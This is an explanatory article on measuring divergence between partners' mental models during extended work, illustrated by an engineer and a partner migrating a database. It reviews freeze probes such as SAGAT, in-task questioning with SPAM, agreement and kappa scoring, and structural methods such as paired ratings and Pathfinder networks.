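# Measuring divergence between partners' mental models during extended work

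## What it means for partners' mental models to diverge

People who work on something together for hours or weeks each form a mental model of how it works, what is finished, and what comes next. These models can diverge even when everyone is acting in good faith. Psychologists and engineers have studied this problem since about 1990, mostly in aircrews and military teams, and have developed ways to measure it. Researchers now apply the same concepts to teams of people and AI systems, though *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of this newer work, says it is unclear how the central idea changes when one partner is an AI.

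Suppose an engineer and a partner spend three days moving a company's database to a new server, copying each table and then checking the copy against the original. On the second day the check on the payments table keeps timing out, so the partner skips it, intending to come back later, and ticks the table off on the shared checklist. The partner uses a tick to mean "copied", but the engineer takes it to mean "copied and checked". The next morning the engineer asks whether payments is done, the partner says yes, and the engineer arranges to wipe the old server that evening. Neither has lied, and nothing in the exchange would alert either of them to the misunderstanding.

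Two partners' mental models diverge when, at a given moment, they hold different beliefs about a fact that both need. The partner might be a colleague or an AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with some independence. Drift is the growth of divergence over time. For example, the partners might hold different beliefs about one table on the second day and about five on the third.

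### Mental models and situation awareness

A mental model is the organised knowledge a person uses to explain and predict how a task, system or team works. *Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006) quotes a 1986 definition by Rouse and Morris, in which a mental model lets people describe a system's purpose and form, explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. A mental model can be useful even if it is wrong. For example, people who misunderstand how a calculator works may press the clear key many more times than necessary but still get correct sums. A shared mental model is the part of team members' mental models that is the same or compatible.

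Situation awareness is a separate concept that means knowing what is happening now, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley treats these as three levels, each depending on the one below it. In the database case, the first level is noticing that the payments check never finished. The second is understanding that the copy may therefore lack rows. The third is foreseeing that nobody can recover those rows once the old server is gone.

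Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, a report for the US Air Force, distinguish team situation awareness from shared situation awareness. Team situation awareness is the degree to which every member has the awareness their own responsibilities require. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which members have the same awareness of what more than one of them needs to know. If only the partner needs to know when the copying tool's licence runs out, and the partner forgets the date, team situation awareness suffers but shared situation awareness does not change. Divergence over the payments table reduces both, because both partners act on it.

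### What partners know, and how fast it changes

Some of what the engineer and the partner know will still be true next month, such as how the copying tool behaves, who checks which tables and what a tick means. The rest concerns the task state, which is the set of facts about the job at a given moment, such as what is done, what is open, what they decided and what comes next. *Measuring Team Knowledge* (Cooke, Salas and colleagues, 2000), still the standard review of measurement in this area, makes the same distinction between a long-lasting team mental model, which people bring to the task from training and experience, and a fleeting "team situation model", which they form while doing it.

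A partner's quickly changing picture of the situation depends on knowledge that changes more slowly. Endsley and Jones point out that two people with different mental models will draw different conclusions from the same data, as with the tick on the checklist. Telling the engineer about the payments table would correct one belief, but the partners would still take a tick to mean different things, which could cause another misunderstanding.

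How quickly knowledge changes also affects which method suits it. For slow-changing knowledge, Cooke and colleagues recommend interviews, questionnaires and what they call conceptual methods, in which people judge how closely ideas are related and software turns the judgements into a map. People usually do these away from the work, which does little harm because knowledge that changes over weeks or months will hardly change during the session. For fast-changing knowledge of the task state, they favour observation and process tracing, which means collecting actions, messages or spoken thoughts while the work goes on. They also mention asking people brief factual questions mid-task. They reasoned their way to this advice from a literature they call sparse, without trials that compared the methods, and at the time hardly anyone had measured fast-changing knowledge in teams.

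Published work often blurs the distinction between a person's mental model and their beliefs about the current situation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), for example, includes perception of current states in its account of mental models. The 2022 review of human-AI teams criticizes studies that claim to have identified a person's mental model when they have only inferred what the person currently believes. Readers should check which of the two a study examined.

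Knowledge can also be divided by subject into taskwork and teamwork. Taskwork knowledge covers equipment and procedures, such as how the copying tool handles a timeout or the order in which the tables must be copied. Teamwork knowledge covers the partners and how they work together, including who is responsible for what, what each is good at and when each expects to hear from the other. An earlier scheme had four models (equipment, task, team interaction and team), which researchers later combined into these two. In Lim and Klein's study of 71 infantry teams in the Singapore army, teams whose members had similar taskwork models tended to have similar teamwork models, but the correlation of 0.55 is too weak for a measure of one to substitute for a measure of the other.

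### Agreeing and being right

Similarity is how closely partners' answers, or their knowledge structures, match each other. Accuracy is how closely one partner's answers match the reference state, the best available record of how things really stand. (Many authors call it ground truth.)

Cooke and colleagues illustrate the difference between similarity and accuracy with an invented ten-question test for a pilot and a navigator. The two give the same answer to six questions, so their similarity is 60%. The pilot gets four right and the navigator six, for an average accuracy of 50%. The navigator also got right everything the pilot did, so four of the six agreements are correct and the other two are shared mistakes. If they had chosen the same wrong answer every time, similarity would have been 100% and accuracy zero. If they had disagreed on every question, their average accuracy could not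 have passed 50%, because each question has only one right answer and at most one of them could have given it.

Endsley and Jones call sharing a mistake the most dangerous state a crew can be in, because no disagreement alerts the members to the problem and both may go on believing the error until an outside event exposes it. Their example of such an event is a terrain warning for a mountain that should not have been on the flight path. If the engineer and the partner both wrongly believed that the payments check had run, comparing their beliefs would not reveal the mistake, and the first sign of it might be a customer's missing payment.

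Researchers disagree about whether two people who are wrong in the same way "share" awareness. Endsley and Jones count it as shared but incorrect. Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, hold that awareness is shared only when it is also accurate. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, and it matters less if a measurement reports similarity and accuracy as separate numbers. Under the definitions used here, when both partners hold the same mistaken belief, there is a discrepancy between that belief and the reference state but no divergence between the partners.

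Saner and colleagues warn that counting the facts people report in open-ended accounts can make an inaccurate picture look complete. In their example, the situation consists of seven facts and one person reports seven, but two of those are false and two true ones are missing.

Studies before Lim and Klein's had disagreed about whether accuracy mattered at all. Lim and Klein measured the similarity and accuracy of mental models in their infantry teams ten weeks after the teams formed. They judged accuracy against the averaged judgements of three army captains. Three weeks later, assessors rated each team on six military tasks. Similarity and accuracy correlated at 0.57 for taskwork and 0.53 for teamwork, so either one accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the other. For taskwork, accuracy correlated more strongly with performance than similarity did (0.42 against 0.29), and each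 still predicted performance when the analysis controlled for the other. The teamwork results were weaker, with similarity just short of statistical significance. Lim and Klein had also expected similarity to help more when the models were accurate. They found no sign of this, though 71 teams is a small sample for detecting such an effect.

For some items, the partners only need to agree. A tick has no inherently correct meaning, so it can mean "copied" as long as both partners read it that way. Other items have a correct answer, such as whether the payments copy matches the original, and agreement on these is of little use unless the partners are also right.

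### Which differences count

Partners divide up work so that neither has to know everything. Cooke and colleagues observe that a nurse and a surgeon need some knowledge in common, but the nurse does not need all of the surgeon's. Their knowledge does have to be compatible, so that they can anticipate each other and their actions fit together. In *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas give an example from a fighter aircraft. The pilot probably need not understand in detail how the radar works, since that is the navigator's job. But the pilot should know when the radar is failing to give the navigator crucial information, so that the pilot can supply it some other way. Stout and colleagues offer this as informed speculation, and say empirical work is needed to establish exactly which parts of partners' knowledge must overlap.

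Some evidence suggests that specialised knowledge is normal in working teams. Cooke and colleagues cite a study in which people who held the same role on different teams had more similar knowledge than people within one team. If every difference had counted as a fault, those teams would have scored worse for dividing the labour. Trying to remove all such differences also has a drawback. Endsley and Jones warn that sharing every detail of each person's job would make the needed information hard to find.

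A difference counts as divergence only where both partners need the item. The engineer does not need to know which compression setting the partner chose for the copy unless that setting determines whether the old server can read the files in an emergency, in which case not knowing it counts as divergence. Need depends on the job and the moment, so somebody has to work out what each partner's decisions require before anyone can count divergences.

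### Why long work raises the risk

Partners who do a short task side by side get a great deal of alignment without effort, because they see the same screen and hear the same alarm. Endsley and Jones compare a car passenger, who stops talking when the traffic turns dangerous, with a phone caller, who cannot see the road and keeps chatting to the driver. When work runs over days, partners tend to become more like the caller, because they take different shifts or different parts of the job and each learns things while the other is away.

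Someone has to pass on every such discovery, and the partner never reported the skipped check. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, treat communication as the foundation of shared understanding in teams, and the 2022 review likewise argues that people's models come to match only through interaction. A longer job gives partners more chances to talk, and Cooke and colleagues report one study in which team members learned more about each other's roles as the work went on. But a longer job also risks divergence when things change faster than partners tell each other about them.

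Partners who work apart rely on records such as checklists, plans and handover notes. A record describes the job as it stood when someone wrote it, but it looks just as authoritative after the job has changed. An exercise that Endsley and Jones describe suggests how heavily people can rely on such material. Some teams watched a video beforehand that walked them through the mission. They did very well where events followed the video, but where events departed from it, they were far more likely than other teams to fall into traps the organisers had planted. Partners trust a checklist in much the same way, although a checklist may be three days old and the teams watched the video before a single exercise.

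### What a measurement has to settle first

Whatever the method, someone has to decide which items to ask about. According to the 2022 review, researchers can measure only what they think to ask, and the partners' most dangerous difference may concern something that neither they nor the researchers would have listed. A list of only the tables known to be troublesome would have left out payments, which the engineer thought was fine.

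To find a divergence, the partners have to be questioned separately. Cooke and colleagues imagine a pilot who knows of a threat at point A and a co-pilot who knows of another at point B but keeps quiet out of deference. Questioned together, the crew might report only A. That answer could be a fair guide to how the crew will act, which is why Cooke and colleagues would like to see more measurement of whole teams, but it hides the divergence. Asking partners whether they agree doesn't reveal a divergence either, because it measures perceived mutual understanding, and the engineer and the partner would both have said yes on the third morning.

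Measuring accuracy requires a reference state, and a good one can be hard to find. In a simulation, the instructor controls events and knows what is true. Elsewhere, researchers often rely on experts, who differ from one another. On a scale where 1 means identical, Lim and Klein's three captains averaged 0.71 with one another on taskwork and 0.59 on teamwork. For the database, the server's logs would be a suitable reference, but the shared checklist would not, since it misled the engineer.

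Finally, both partners' answers must refer to the same moment. Otherwise, a difference between them may only reflect that the job moved on between the two sets of questions. Repeated questioning measures beliefs only at intervals, and each interruption disturbs the work. The questions can also change the beliefs, an effect called reactivity. For example, an engineer asked whether the check on the payments table finished may well go and look.

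## Stopping the work to question both partners

The most direct way to find a divergence is to halt the work, hide whatever the partners have been looking at and ask each of them the same questions, a method called a freeze probe. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley devised for simulators. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of 14 earlier reviews, covers 38 measurement methods. It finds the strongest evidence for probing techniques, especially SAGAT, but also the most complaints that they are awkward to use.

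### Running a freeze probe

The questions come from Goal-Directed Task Analysis, a method for working out what each role has to know. The analyst lists a person's goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the facts each decision depends on. Every fact becomes a possible question. For example, one of the engineer's goals is to retire the old server. This requires deciding when to wipe it, which depends on whether every table has passed its check. According to the 2026 review, the method's published instructions lack practical detail. Choosing SAGAT questions therefore takes judgement, even though scoring the answers is objective.

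The analyst does this for both roles and marks the facts that appear on both lists, since only those can reveal a divergence. The analyst can still use the other questions to check whether each partner knows their own job. In *Multi-method Approach to Team Situation Awareness*, Sulistyawati, Chui and Wickens (2008) asked participants in simulated air combat about matters in their own and a teammate's areas of responsibility. They also measured participants' confidence in their answers and their awareness of the teammate's workload and knowledge.

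*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* follows Endsley and recommends questions that are relevant and clear, ask for facts rather than opinions, and have plainly right or wrong answers. "Is the migration going well?" asks for an opinion. "Is the payments table done?" is unclear, because the partners mean different things by "done" and would both say yes. "Has anyone finished comparing the payments copy with the original?" would get a yes from the engineer and a no from the partner. Asking about every table in the same form is best, since a question about payments alone would tip the engineer off.

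Each of Endsley's three levels of awareness needs its own questions. The table takes some questions from a military rescue exercise that Saner and colleagues studied and pairs them with equivalents for the database. Saner and colleagues did not sort their questions by level, so the sorting here is only illustrative.

| Level | Rescue exercise | Database move |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many incidents are you aware of? | Which tables have a finished check? |
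| Meaning | Is the threat to the stranded people in each incident high, medium or low? | Which copies could be missing rows? |
| Projection | What more do you need to carry out a recovery? | If we wiped the old server tonight, which data could we lose for good? |

The work then stops, or freezes, at a moment the partners cannot predict. The 2026 review recommends three to five practice trials beforehand and no freeze in the first three minutes of a session. After that, it suggests at least two or three freezes, three to six minutes apart, each with 10 to 15 questions and lasting at most two minutes.

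Those timings suit a simulator session but not a job that takes days. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a military exercise that paused twice a day, at set times, for a questionnaire on each staff member's screen and resumed once they had answered. Set times are easier to organise, but someone who knows when the questions will arrive can reread the checklist just beforehand. The right interval over a long job also depends on how fast the task state changes.

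The displays go blank before the questions appear. In the database example, the partners would close the checklist, the terminal and their chat. Otherwise they might answer from the checklist instead of from what they believe. An AI agent has no screen to blank, so it needs a substitute for this step. The partners then answer separately and at the same time. Saner and colleagues banned all communication during their stops.

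Somebody also has to record the reference state at that same moment. In the rescue exercise, the coordinator who fed new incidents to the trainees also had to write down the correct answers, which is one reason the researchers settled for seven questions. For the database, an automatic copy of the server logs at each freeze would let the analyst work out the correct answers later. The copying tool may keep running while people answer, so the questions should name a time, such as "as of 2 pm".

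### Scoring a pair of answers

In a 2002 report that Saner and colleagues build on, Jones and Endsley list five possible outcomes when two team members answer the same question. Suppose the question is how many copied tables still need checking, and the correct answer is three.

| Engineer's answer | Partner's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Both right: shared and accurate |
| 3 | 1 | Only the engineer is right: not shared |
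| 1 | 3 | Only the partner is right: not shared |
| 1 | 2 | Both wrong, with different answers |
| 1 | 1 | Both wrong, with the same answer: shared but inaccurate |

The middle three outcomes are divergences, but they call for different remedies. If one partner is right, a conversation may be enough to correct the other. If both are wrong and give different answers, they would learn from talking that something is wrong, but they would have to look at the server to find the right answer. If both give the same wrong answer, talking will only reassure them.

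Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, so the fourth outcome can never appear, and two different misunderstandings may look like one shared mistake. The scheme also has no place for "don't know". If the analyst marks that as wrong, two partners who both know they don't know the answer will look like two partners who share a false belief, although the first pair would probably check before wiping anything. Offering "don't know" as an answer and counting it separately is safer.

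### When answers are only partly right

Saner and colleagues wanted a score that allowed for partial knowledge, since a trainee in the rescue exercise might name the right coordinator for two incidents out of three. They also wanted it to give no credit for shared mistakes, which do not help a pair deal with the situation.

Their participants were 17 contractors and service personnel learning to coordinate the rescue of missing or captured people for the US military. Over three days, the trainees worked through five scenarios, which ranged from a capsized fishing boat to a plane shot down over a hostile country. Each scenario had two hours of planning and three to four hours of action. The trainees worked in four groups, or cells, in separate places, and changed cells between scenarios. Three cells handled Army, Navy and Special Operations rescues, and a joint cell oversaw them all.

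The researchers stopped each scenario at three random times and asked the same seven questions in the same order. The first question was how many incidents the trainee knew of, and most of the others were about the details of each one. A trainee who had imagined an incident would therefore go on to describe it.

Saner and colleagues call the plain average of a trainee's scores "inflated" because it penalises imaginary incidents too little. To get what they call the true score, they average the scores on every question except the first, then multiply by the trainee's accuracy on the first. If there are three incidents and a trainee reports four, the error is one third, so the true score is 67% of the average on the other questions.

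For a pair, they begin by comparing the two trainees' scores on each question, p₁ and p₂:

similarity = 1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂)

Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give a similarity of 0.8. If either trainee scores zero, the similarity is zero. The researchers average these similarities without the first question, and then reduce the average according to both trainees' errors in counting incidents, e₁ and e₂:

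true shared score = average similarity × (1 − √(e₁² + e₂²))

If there are three incidents and one trainee reports four while the other reports two, each has an error of one third. The square root of the sum of the squared errors is 0.47, so the pair's average similarity is reduced to 53% of its original value.

The corrections lowered the mean individual score from 0.27 to 0.21 and the mean score for pairs from 0.60 to 0.40. No trainee answered everything correctly at any stop.

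The pairs' scores are about twice the individual ones, even though two people cannot have more correct knowledge in common than either of them has alone. This happens because the formula compares how much each person got right, not what each person answered. If the engineer knows the state of half the tables and the partner knows the state of the other half, both score 0.5 and their similarity is a perfect 1, although they have no correct answer in common. Saner and colleagues wanted to credit only knowledge that is shared and correct, and the formula does not do this.

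The correction for miscounted incidents has a similar problem. Saner and colleagues intended it to penalise partners more for erring in opposite directions than for making the same mistake. But squaring an error removes its sign, so if there were three incidents, two trainees who both report four receive the same penalty as a pair who report four and two.

Saner and colleagues had little choice but to work with scores instead of answers, because the coordinator marked most answers by proportion correct and the exact errors were not recorded. They say their formula would be unnecessary if every answer could be broken down into items that are either right or wrong. An analyst who has the answers item by item should count the five outcomes instead of using the formula.

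Their best-known finding is that, over the whole exercise, pairs further from the joint cell, the intended organisational hub, scored higher on shared awareness (a regression weight of 0.50). They had expected the closest pairs to score highest. In the closest pairs, both partners worked in the joint cell, and in the most distant, they worked in two different branch cells.

The results varied by scenario. In each of the first three, pairs further from the hub had lower scores, as predicted (a weight of −0.26 each time). The fourth showed no reliable effect, and in the fifth, pairs further from the hub had higher scores (a weight of 0.45). Saner and colleagues suggest that the branch cells learned to pass information directly to each other, and that by the end most trainees had served in the joint cell and knew how it worked. Physical distance mattered much less than membership of the joint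 cell.

This is weak evidence about hubs in general. The 136 pairs came from 17 people, each of whom appears in 16 pairs, so treating the pairs as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. Because of how the formula works, the score that rose with distance from the hub measures how similar the partners' accuracy was rather than how much they agreed.

### Agreement without a reference state

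Outside a simulation, there may be nobody who knows the correct answers. In *The 'similarity index' as a measure of situation awareness in field studies*, Sætrevik and Eid (2013) instead compare each person's answers with either the team's average answer or the answers of the member they assume to be best informed. They developed this method in two field experiments with emergency management teams in the oil and gas industry. They argue that similarity to the average could measure the team's shared mental model, and similarity to the best-informed member could indicate situation awareness.

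With only two partners, the first version adds nothing to a direct comparison, since both are equally far from their average. The second version substitutes a person for the reference state, so its accuracy depends on who is chosen. For the payments table, the obvious choice is the partner, who ran the checks and knows that the payments check never finished. But if the partner had forgotten this and the engineer had read the logs, the engineer's correct answer would count as the error.

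Beaugé, Kusch and colleagues (2026), in *Checklist- and algorithm-based simulation training produce comparable improvements*, used agreement scores to evaluate training for hospital trauma teams. They gave a questionnaire to 29 teams (186 people) before and after a six-hour course in the teams' own trauma rooms. The questionnaire covered teamwork knowledge, which changes slowly, and was not a freeze probe. Twenty-six questions dealt with who is responsible for what, and 28 with who should communicate with whom.

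For questions that allowed one answer, the team's score was the proportion of pairs of members who gave the same answer. A team of five has ten pairs. If three members name the surgeon and two name the anaesthetist, three pairs match on the surgeon and one on the anaesthetist, so the team scores 0.4. For questions that allowed several answers, the score was the proportion of answers that overlapped.

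Fifteen teams trained with checklists and 14 with a standard step-by-step treatment sequence. Agreement about responsibilities rose from 61% to 74% in the checklist teams and from 62% to 71% in the others. Agreement about communication rose only from 81% to 83% in the checklist teams and from 80% to 82% in the others. The differences between the two kinds of training were not statistically significant.

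There was no untrained group, so some of the gain may have come from answering the same questionnaire twice. The scores also cannot show whether the teams agreed on the right person for each task. The starting scores for common understanding of communication (about 81%) and of responsibilities (about 62%) are not directly comparable, because the two sets of questions had different formats and scoring rules. Beaugé and colleagues say these differences affected both the starting scores and the room for improvement.

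### Agreement by chance

Raw agreement can also look high because both partners tend to favor the same answer. Suppose the engineer and the partner agree that "done" means copied and checked, and then each say whether each of the database's 40 tables is done. Each answers "done" for 32 tables, or 80%. Their answers match on 30, an agreement of 0.75.

| | Partner: done | Partner: not done |
|---|---|---|
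| **Engineer: done** | 27 | 5 |
| **Engineer: not done** | 5 | 3 |

If each partner's answers had no connection with the other's, both would still say "done" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the tables and "not done" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They would therefore agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, expresses how far the observed agreement goes beyond chance as a fraction of the furthest it could go:

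kappa = (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. The low value here fits the counts in the table. Of the 13 tables that at least one partner thinks are unfinished, both partners think so for only three.

Kappa can be low towards the end of a job, when nearly everything is done, even if the partners agree about almost all of it. If each partner says "done" for 38 of the 40 tables and their answers match on 38 (37 done and one unfinished), their raw agreement is 0.95. Kappa is only 0.47, because they disagree about two of the three tables that either thinks is unfinished. Kappa also doesn't measure whether their answers are correct. Reports of kappa should include the raw agreement and list the disputed tables, since the partners need that list to resolve their disagreements.

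### What stopping the work does to the answers

Interrupting people might change how they work afterwards. In a 2021 meta-analysis that *Measuring Situation Awareness* summarises, Endsley found 11 studies that tested whether SAGAT freezes harmed performance or workload, and none found harm. Other reviews still call the technique intrusive. The 2026 review attributes this partly to different meanings of "intrusive", since some reviewers look at performance and others at disruption to the work or to awareness itself. Some participants have complained about the freezes even though their performance did not suffer.

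Another concern is that people can report only what they remember when the displays are hidden. Endsley's meta-analysis found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, which suggests the technique is not merely a memory test. Still, an engineer who cannot recall the state of table 31 may know exactly where to look it up. An engineer who is sure of a wrong answer is more dangerous, because they see no reason to look. Asking for a confidence rating with each answer, as Sulistyawati and colleagues did, helps distinguish these two cases.

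Questions can also act as cues. The human-factors researchers Sarter and Woods argued in the 1990s that stopping the work to ask questions may disturb the awareness being measured, by influencing what people recall and consider relevant. The 11 studies do not rule this out, because a person's awareness could change without visibly affecting performance. More research is needed on this point, according to the 2026 review.

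Saner and colleagues looked for a practice effect because their trainees were asked the same seven questions at 15 stops. Scores did not rise steadily from one scenario to the next, and they showed no general rise from the first stop to the last within scenarios. But the researchers had made the scenarios progressively harder, which could have hidden an improvement.

Partners may also compare answers after a freeze. The engineer may ask what the partner put for payments, and the divergence will disappear within a minute. This helps the database, but later freezes will show less divergence than they would have without the first one. To estimate the size of this effect, a researcher could freeze some pairs only once, near the end of the job, and compare them with the rest.

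A more basic difficulty is that some live work, such as surgery, can't be stopped for questions. Partners moving a database could stop for ten minutes between tables with little disruption, but this would extend SAGAT beyond the simulators where researchers have mainly tested it. Unlike in a simulator, the researcher would also have to speak up if the answers showed that the engineer was about to wipe a server holding the only complete copy of the payments, even if doing so affected the study's data.

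### Asking while the work continues

The main alternative is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which the work continues and the displays stay visible. The researcher asks one question at a time and records whether the answer is right and how long it takes. A person may put off answering until a convenient moment. Since people can look up the answer, the time taken matters as much as the answer. Someone who already knows it, or knows exactly where to look, should respond faster than someone who has to search. The questions can also form part of the job, for example if a colleague who is in on the study asks them.

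Endsley's meta-analysis favours SAGAT over SPAM. One measure is sensitivity, the percentage of studies in which a technique detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted, such as between two display designs. SAGAT's sensitivity was 85.5% across 152 studies, and 94% across the 64 that used it as intended, with proper freezes, separate analysis by question or level, and enough participants. SPAM's was 64%. SPAM also harmed performance or workload in 6 of the 15 studies that checked. Endsley argues that SPAM tends to sample awareness at quieter moments because a busy person can postpone a question. SPAM scores also correlate with workload.

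This comparison warrants caution. The 94% figure excludes studies with too few participants, which are the most likely to miss a real difference. The 2026 review reports no such screening for SPAM, so 85.5% is the safer number to compare with SPAM's 64%. The review also notes that its evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's own reviews, although those cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers. At least one study, from the construction industry, found SPAM less intrusive than SAGAT.

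Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, object that Endsley's meta-analysis assessed the link between awareness and performance by using statistical significance to score and select published results. Significant results tend to be those where the effect happened to come out large, so selecting them makes the link look stronger than it is. The sensitivity percentages share part of this weakness because they record whether each study detected a difference, not how big it was.

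*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers* cites a study in which SAGAT scores accounted for about half the variation in teamwork ratings, but grades the quality of that evidence as very low.

SPAM has two further drawbacks for measuring divergence that the comparison of sensitivities does not capture. If each partner can postpone a question, the engineer may answer at 2:00 and the other partner at 2:20, and a check may have finished in between. And if the engineer looks at the logs to answer, the question may remove the divergence it was meant to detect. Where the work cannot stop, a researcher could send both partners the same question at once, note when each answers and what each opens before answering,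 and discard pairs of answers given too far apart. This would be a new variant of SPAM and would need its own trial against SAGAT before anyone relied on it.

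## Comparing how partners organise their knowledge

A freeze probe might show that the engineer thinks the payments check has finished while the partner knows it hasn't, but it would not show that they disagree because each connects a tick with a different step of the job. Researchers look for such differences with structural methods, which involve asking each partner how the parts of the job relate to one another.

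These methods first elicit a description of how each person organises their knowledge, then calculate how similar two people's descriptions are. The two steps are easy to confuse because a name like "causal mapping" refers to the elicitation, which is usually paired with a particular formula. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* compares three of these methods and treats the two steps separately, and its results show why the distinction matters.

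### Eliciting each partner's structure

Both partners normally work from the same list of concepts. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* used eight for a fighter-plane game, including "find the enemy" and "protect your teammate", drawn up with the help of three experienced players and the game's technical documents. A short list for the database would be copying a table, checking it, ticking it off and wiping the old server. Letting partners choose their own concepts may give a more realistic picture of what they know, but their lists may not match, which makes comparison difficult.

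| Method | What each partner does | Work for eight concepts | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired ratings | Rates how closely each pair is related | 28 ratings | A grid of numbers |
| Concept map | Puts the concepts in order | One ordering | A chain of seven links |
| Causal map | Rates how each concept affects each of the others | 56 ratings | A grid with directions and signs |
| Card sorting | Sorts cards into piles | Eight placements | A set of groups |

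In paired ratings, each partner rates how closely two concepts are related, often on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). The engineer, who takes a tick to mean that an item has been checked, would give the pair "checking" and "ticking" a high rating, while the partner would give it a low one. The method suits the theory that mental models develop from networks of associations in memory. *Team mental models* (2000), a review of elicitation techniques, uses this assumption as one of its criteria for choosing a method.

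A relatedness rating gives the strength of a connection between two concepts but not its nature. Two partners might both rate the connection between checking and wiping a 6, one because the check has to come first and the other because both jobs need the same password. Lim and Klein list this among the limits of their study, since relatedness ratings can't show what a person thinks causes what.

In one form of concept map, used in the fighter-plane study, players put the eight concepts in the order in which a mission requires them. The score was the number of neighbouring pairs that both players had in the same order. This scoring can be harsh. If the engineer's order is copy, check, tick, wipe and the partner's is copy, tick, check, wipe, they have swapped only two steps but share no neighbouring pairs, so they score zero out of three. An ordering also forces a sequence on things that people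 may do at the same time.

Causal maps record direction as well as strength. On the scale in the fighter-plane study, −3 means that one concept greatly decreases another, 0 means no effect and +3 means a great increase. Each pair of concepts needs two ratings because the effect can differ in each direction. For example, more thorough checking makes it safer to wipe the old server, but wiping the server doesn't make the checks more thorough. The concepts have to be things that can increase or decrease, so "thoroughness of checks" would work better than "check".

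*The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* (van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues, 2022) describes card sorting, in which researchers write important incidents on cards and participants sort them into piles that make sense to them. One simple way to compare two sorts is to list the pairs of cards each person put together. Suppose the engineer puts check, tick and wipe in one pile and copy in another, while the partner puts copy with tick and check with wipe. Together they made four different pairs, and only one of these, check with wipe, appears in both sorts, so the similarity is 1/4, or 0.25.

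In a fifth approach, cognitive mapping, each partner describes the job in their own words rather than working from a fixed list, and researchers code the account into concepts and connections. It is the only one of the five that could reveal a difference nobody thought to ask about, but it depends more on the researchers' judgement.

The time needed depends mostly on the number of ratings, which grows quickly as the list gets longer. At ten seconds each, 28 paired ratings take about five minutes and 56 causal ratings about nine. The soldiers in Lim and Klein's study rated 91 pairs of statements about taskwork and another 91 about teamwork, which would take half an hour at the same speed. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus point out in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (2010) that paired ratings and card sorts are least practical in medical, military and disaster-response teams, where researchers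 think shared mental models matter a great deal.

### Correlation and distance

Once both partners have rated the same pairs, researchers usually calculate the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ratings. The correlation is 1 when the ratings rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one person's ratings fall steadily as the other's rise.

The table adds a third person, a colleague who has worked on similar moves.

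| Pair of steps | Engineer | Partner | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and check | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Copy and tick | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Copy and wipe | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Check and tick | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Check and wipe | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Tick and wipe | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The colleague rated every pair two points lower than the engineer did, so the correlation between their ratings is 1. The correlation between the engineer's and the partner's ratings is −0.08, although they gave the same rating to three of the six pairs.

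The distance ratio, which researchers usually apply to causal maps, measures how far apart the ratings are:

distance ratio = sum of the differences, ignoring signs / largest sum possible

On a seven-point scale, two ratings can differ by at most 6, so the differences across six pairs can add up to at most 36. Dividing the total difference by 36 gives a distance between 0 (identical ratings) and 1 (the greatest possible difference). The engineer and the partner differ by 9 in total, a distance of 0.25, and the engineer and the colleague differ by 12, a distance of 0.33. The partner is therefore closer to the engineer by this measure, although the correlation ranks the colleague closer.

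Both results are correct, but the ratings can't show whether the colleague really thinks the steps are less connected than the engineer does or just avoids the top of the scale. Distance can also understate disagreement, because two people who use only the ratings 3 and 4 cannot be more than 0.17 apart, even if they disagree about every pair. Analysts should therefore report both numbers and list the pairs with the largest differences, since the five-point gap on check and tick would lead the engineer to ask what a tick means.

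Many papers report a "QAP correlation", named after the quadratic assignment procedure. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* explains that its value is the same as a Pearson correlation. The procedure adds a suitable test of statistical significance. An ordinary test treats every rating as independent evidence, but each step appears in several pairs, so one strong opinion about ticks affects half the ratings in the table. QAP shuffles the names of the steps in one person's grid, recalculates the correlation and repeats this many times. If few shuffles produce a correlation as high as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Four steps can be arranged in only 24 ways, so the p-value can never fall below about 0.04, while eight steps can be arranged in 40,320 ways, which allows much lower p-values.

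### Pruning the ratings to a network

Many of these studies use Pathfinder, a program that turns each person's ratings into a network and keeps only the most direct connections. It works with distances, where a small number means closely related, so if 7 means highly related on the rating scale, the analyst first has to reverse the scale by subtracting each rating from 8.

The partner rated "check" and "tick" at 2, which becomes a distance of 6. But the distance from "check" to "copy" is 3 and from "copy" to "tick" is 1, so the route through "copy" is only 4. Pathfinder keeps a link only when no route through other concepts is shorter, so it removes the direct link between "check" and "tick". Lim and Klein see this as a way to reduce noise in the raw ratings.

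The similarity of two networks is the number of links they share, divided by the number of different links that appear in either:

similarity = shared links / (links in one network + links in the other − shared links)

If one partner's network has 5 links, the other's has 6 and they share 4, the similarity is 4 / (5 + 6 − 4) = 4/7, or about 0.57. Subtracting the shared links avoids counting them twice.

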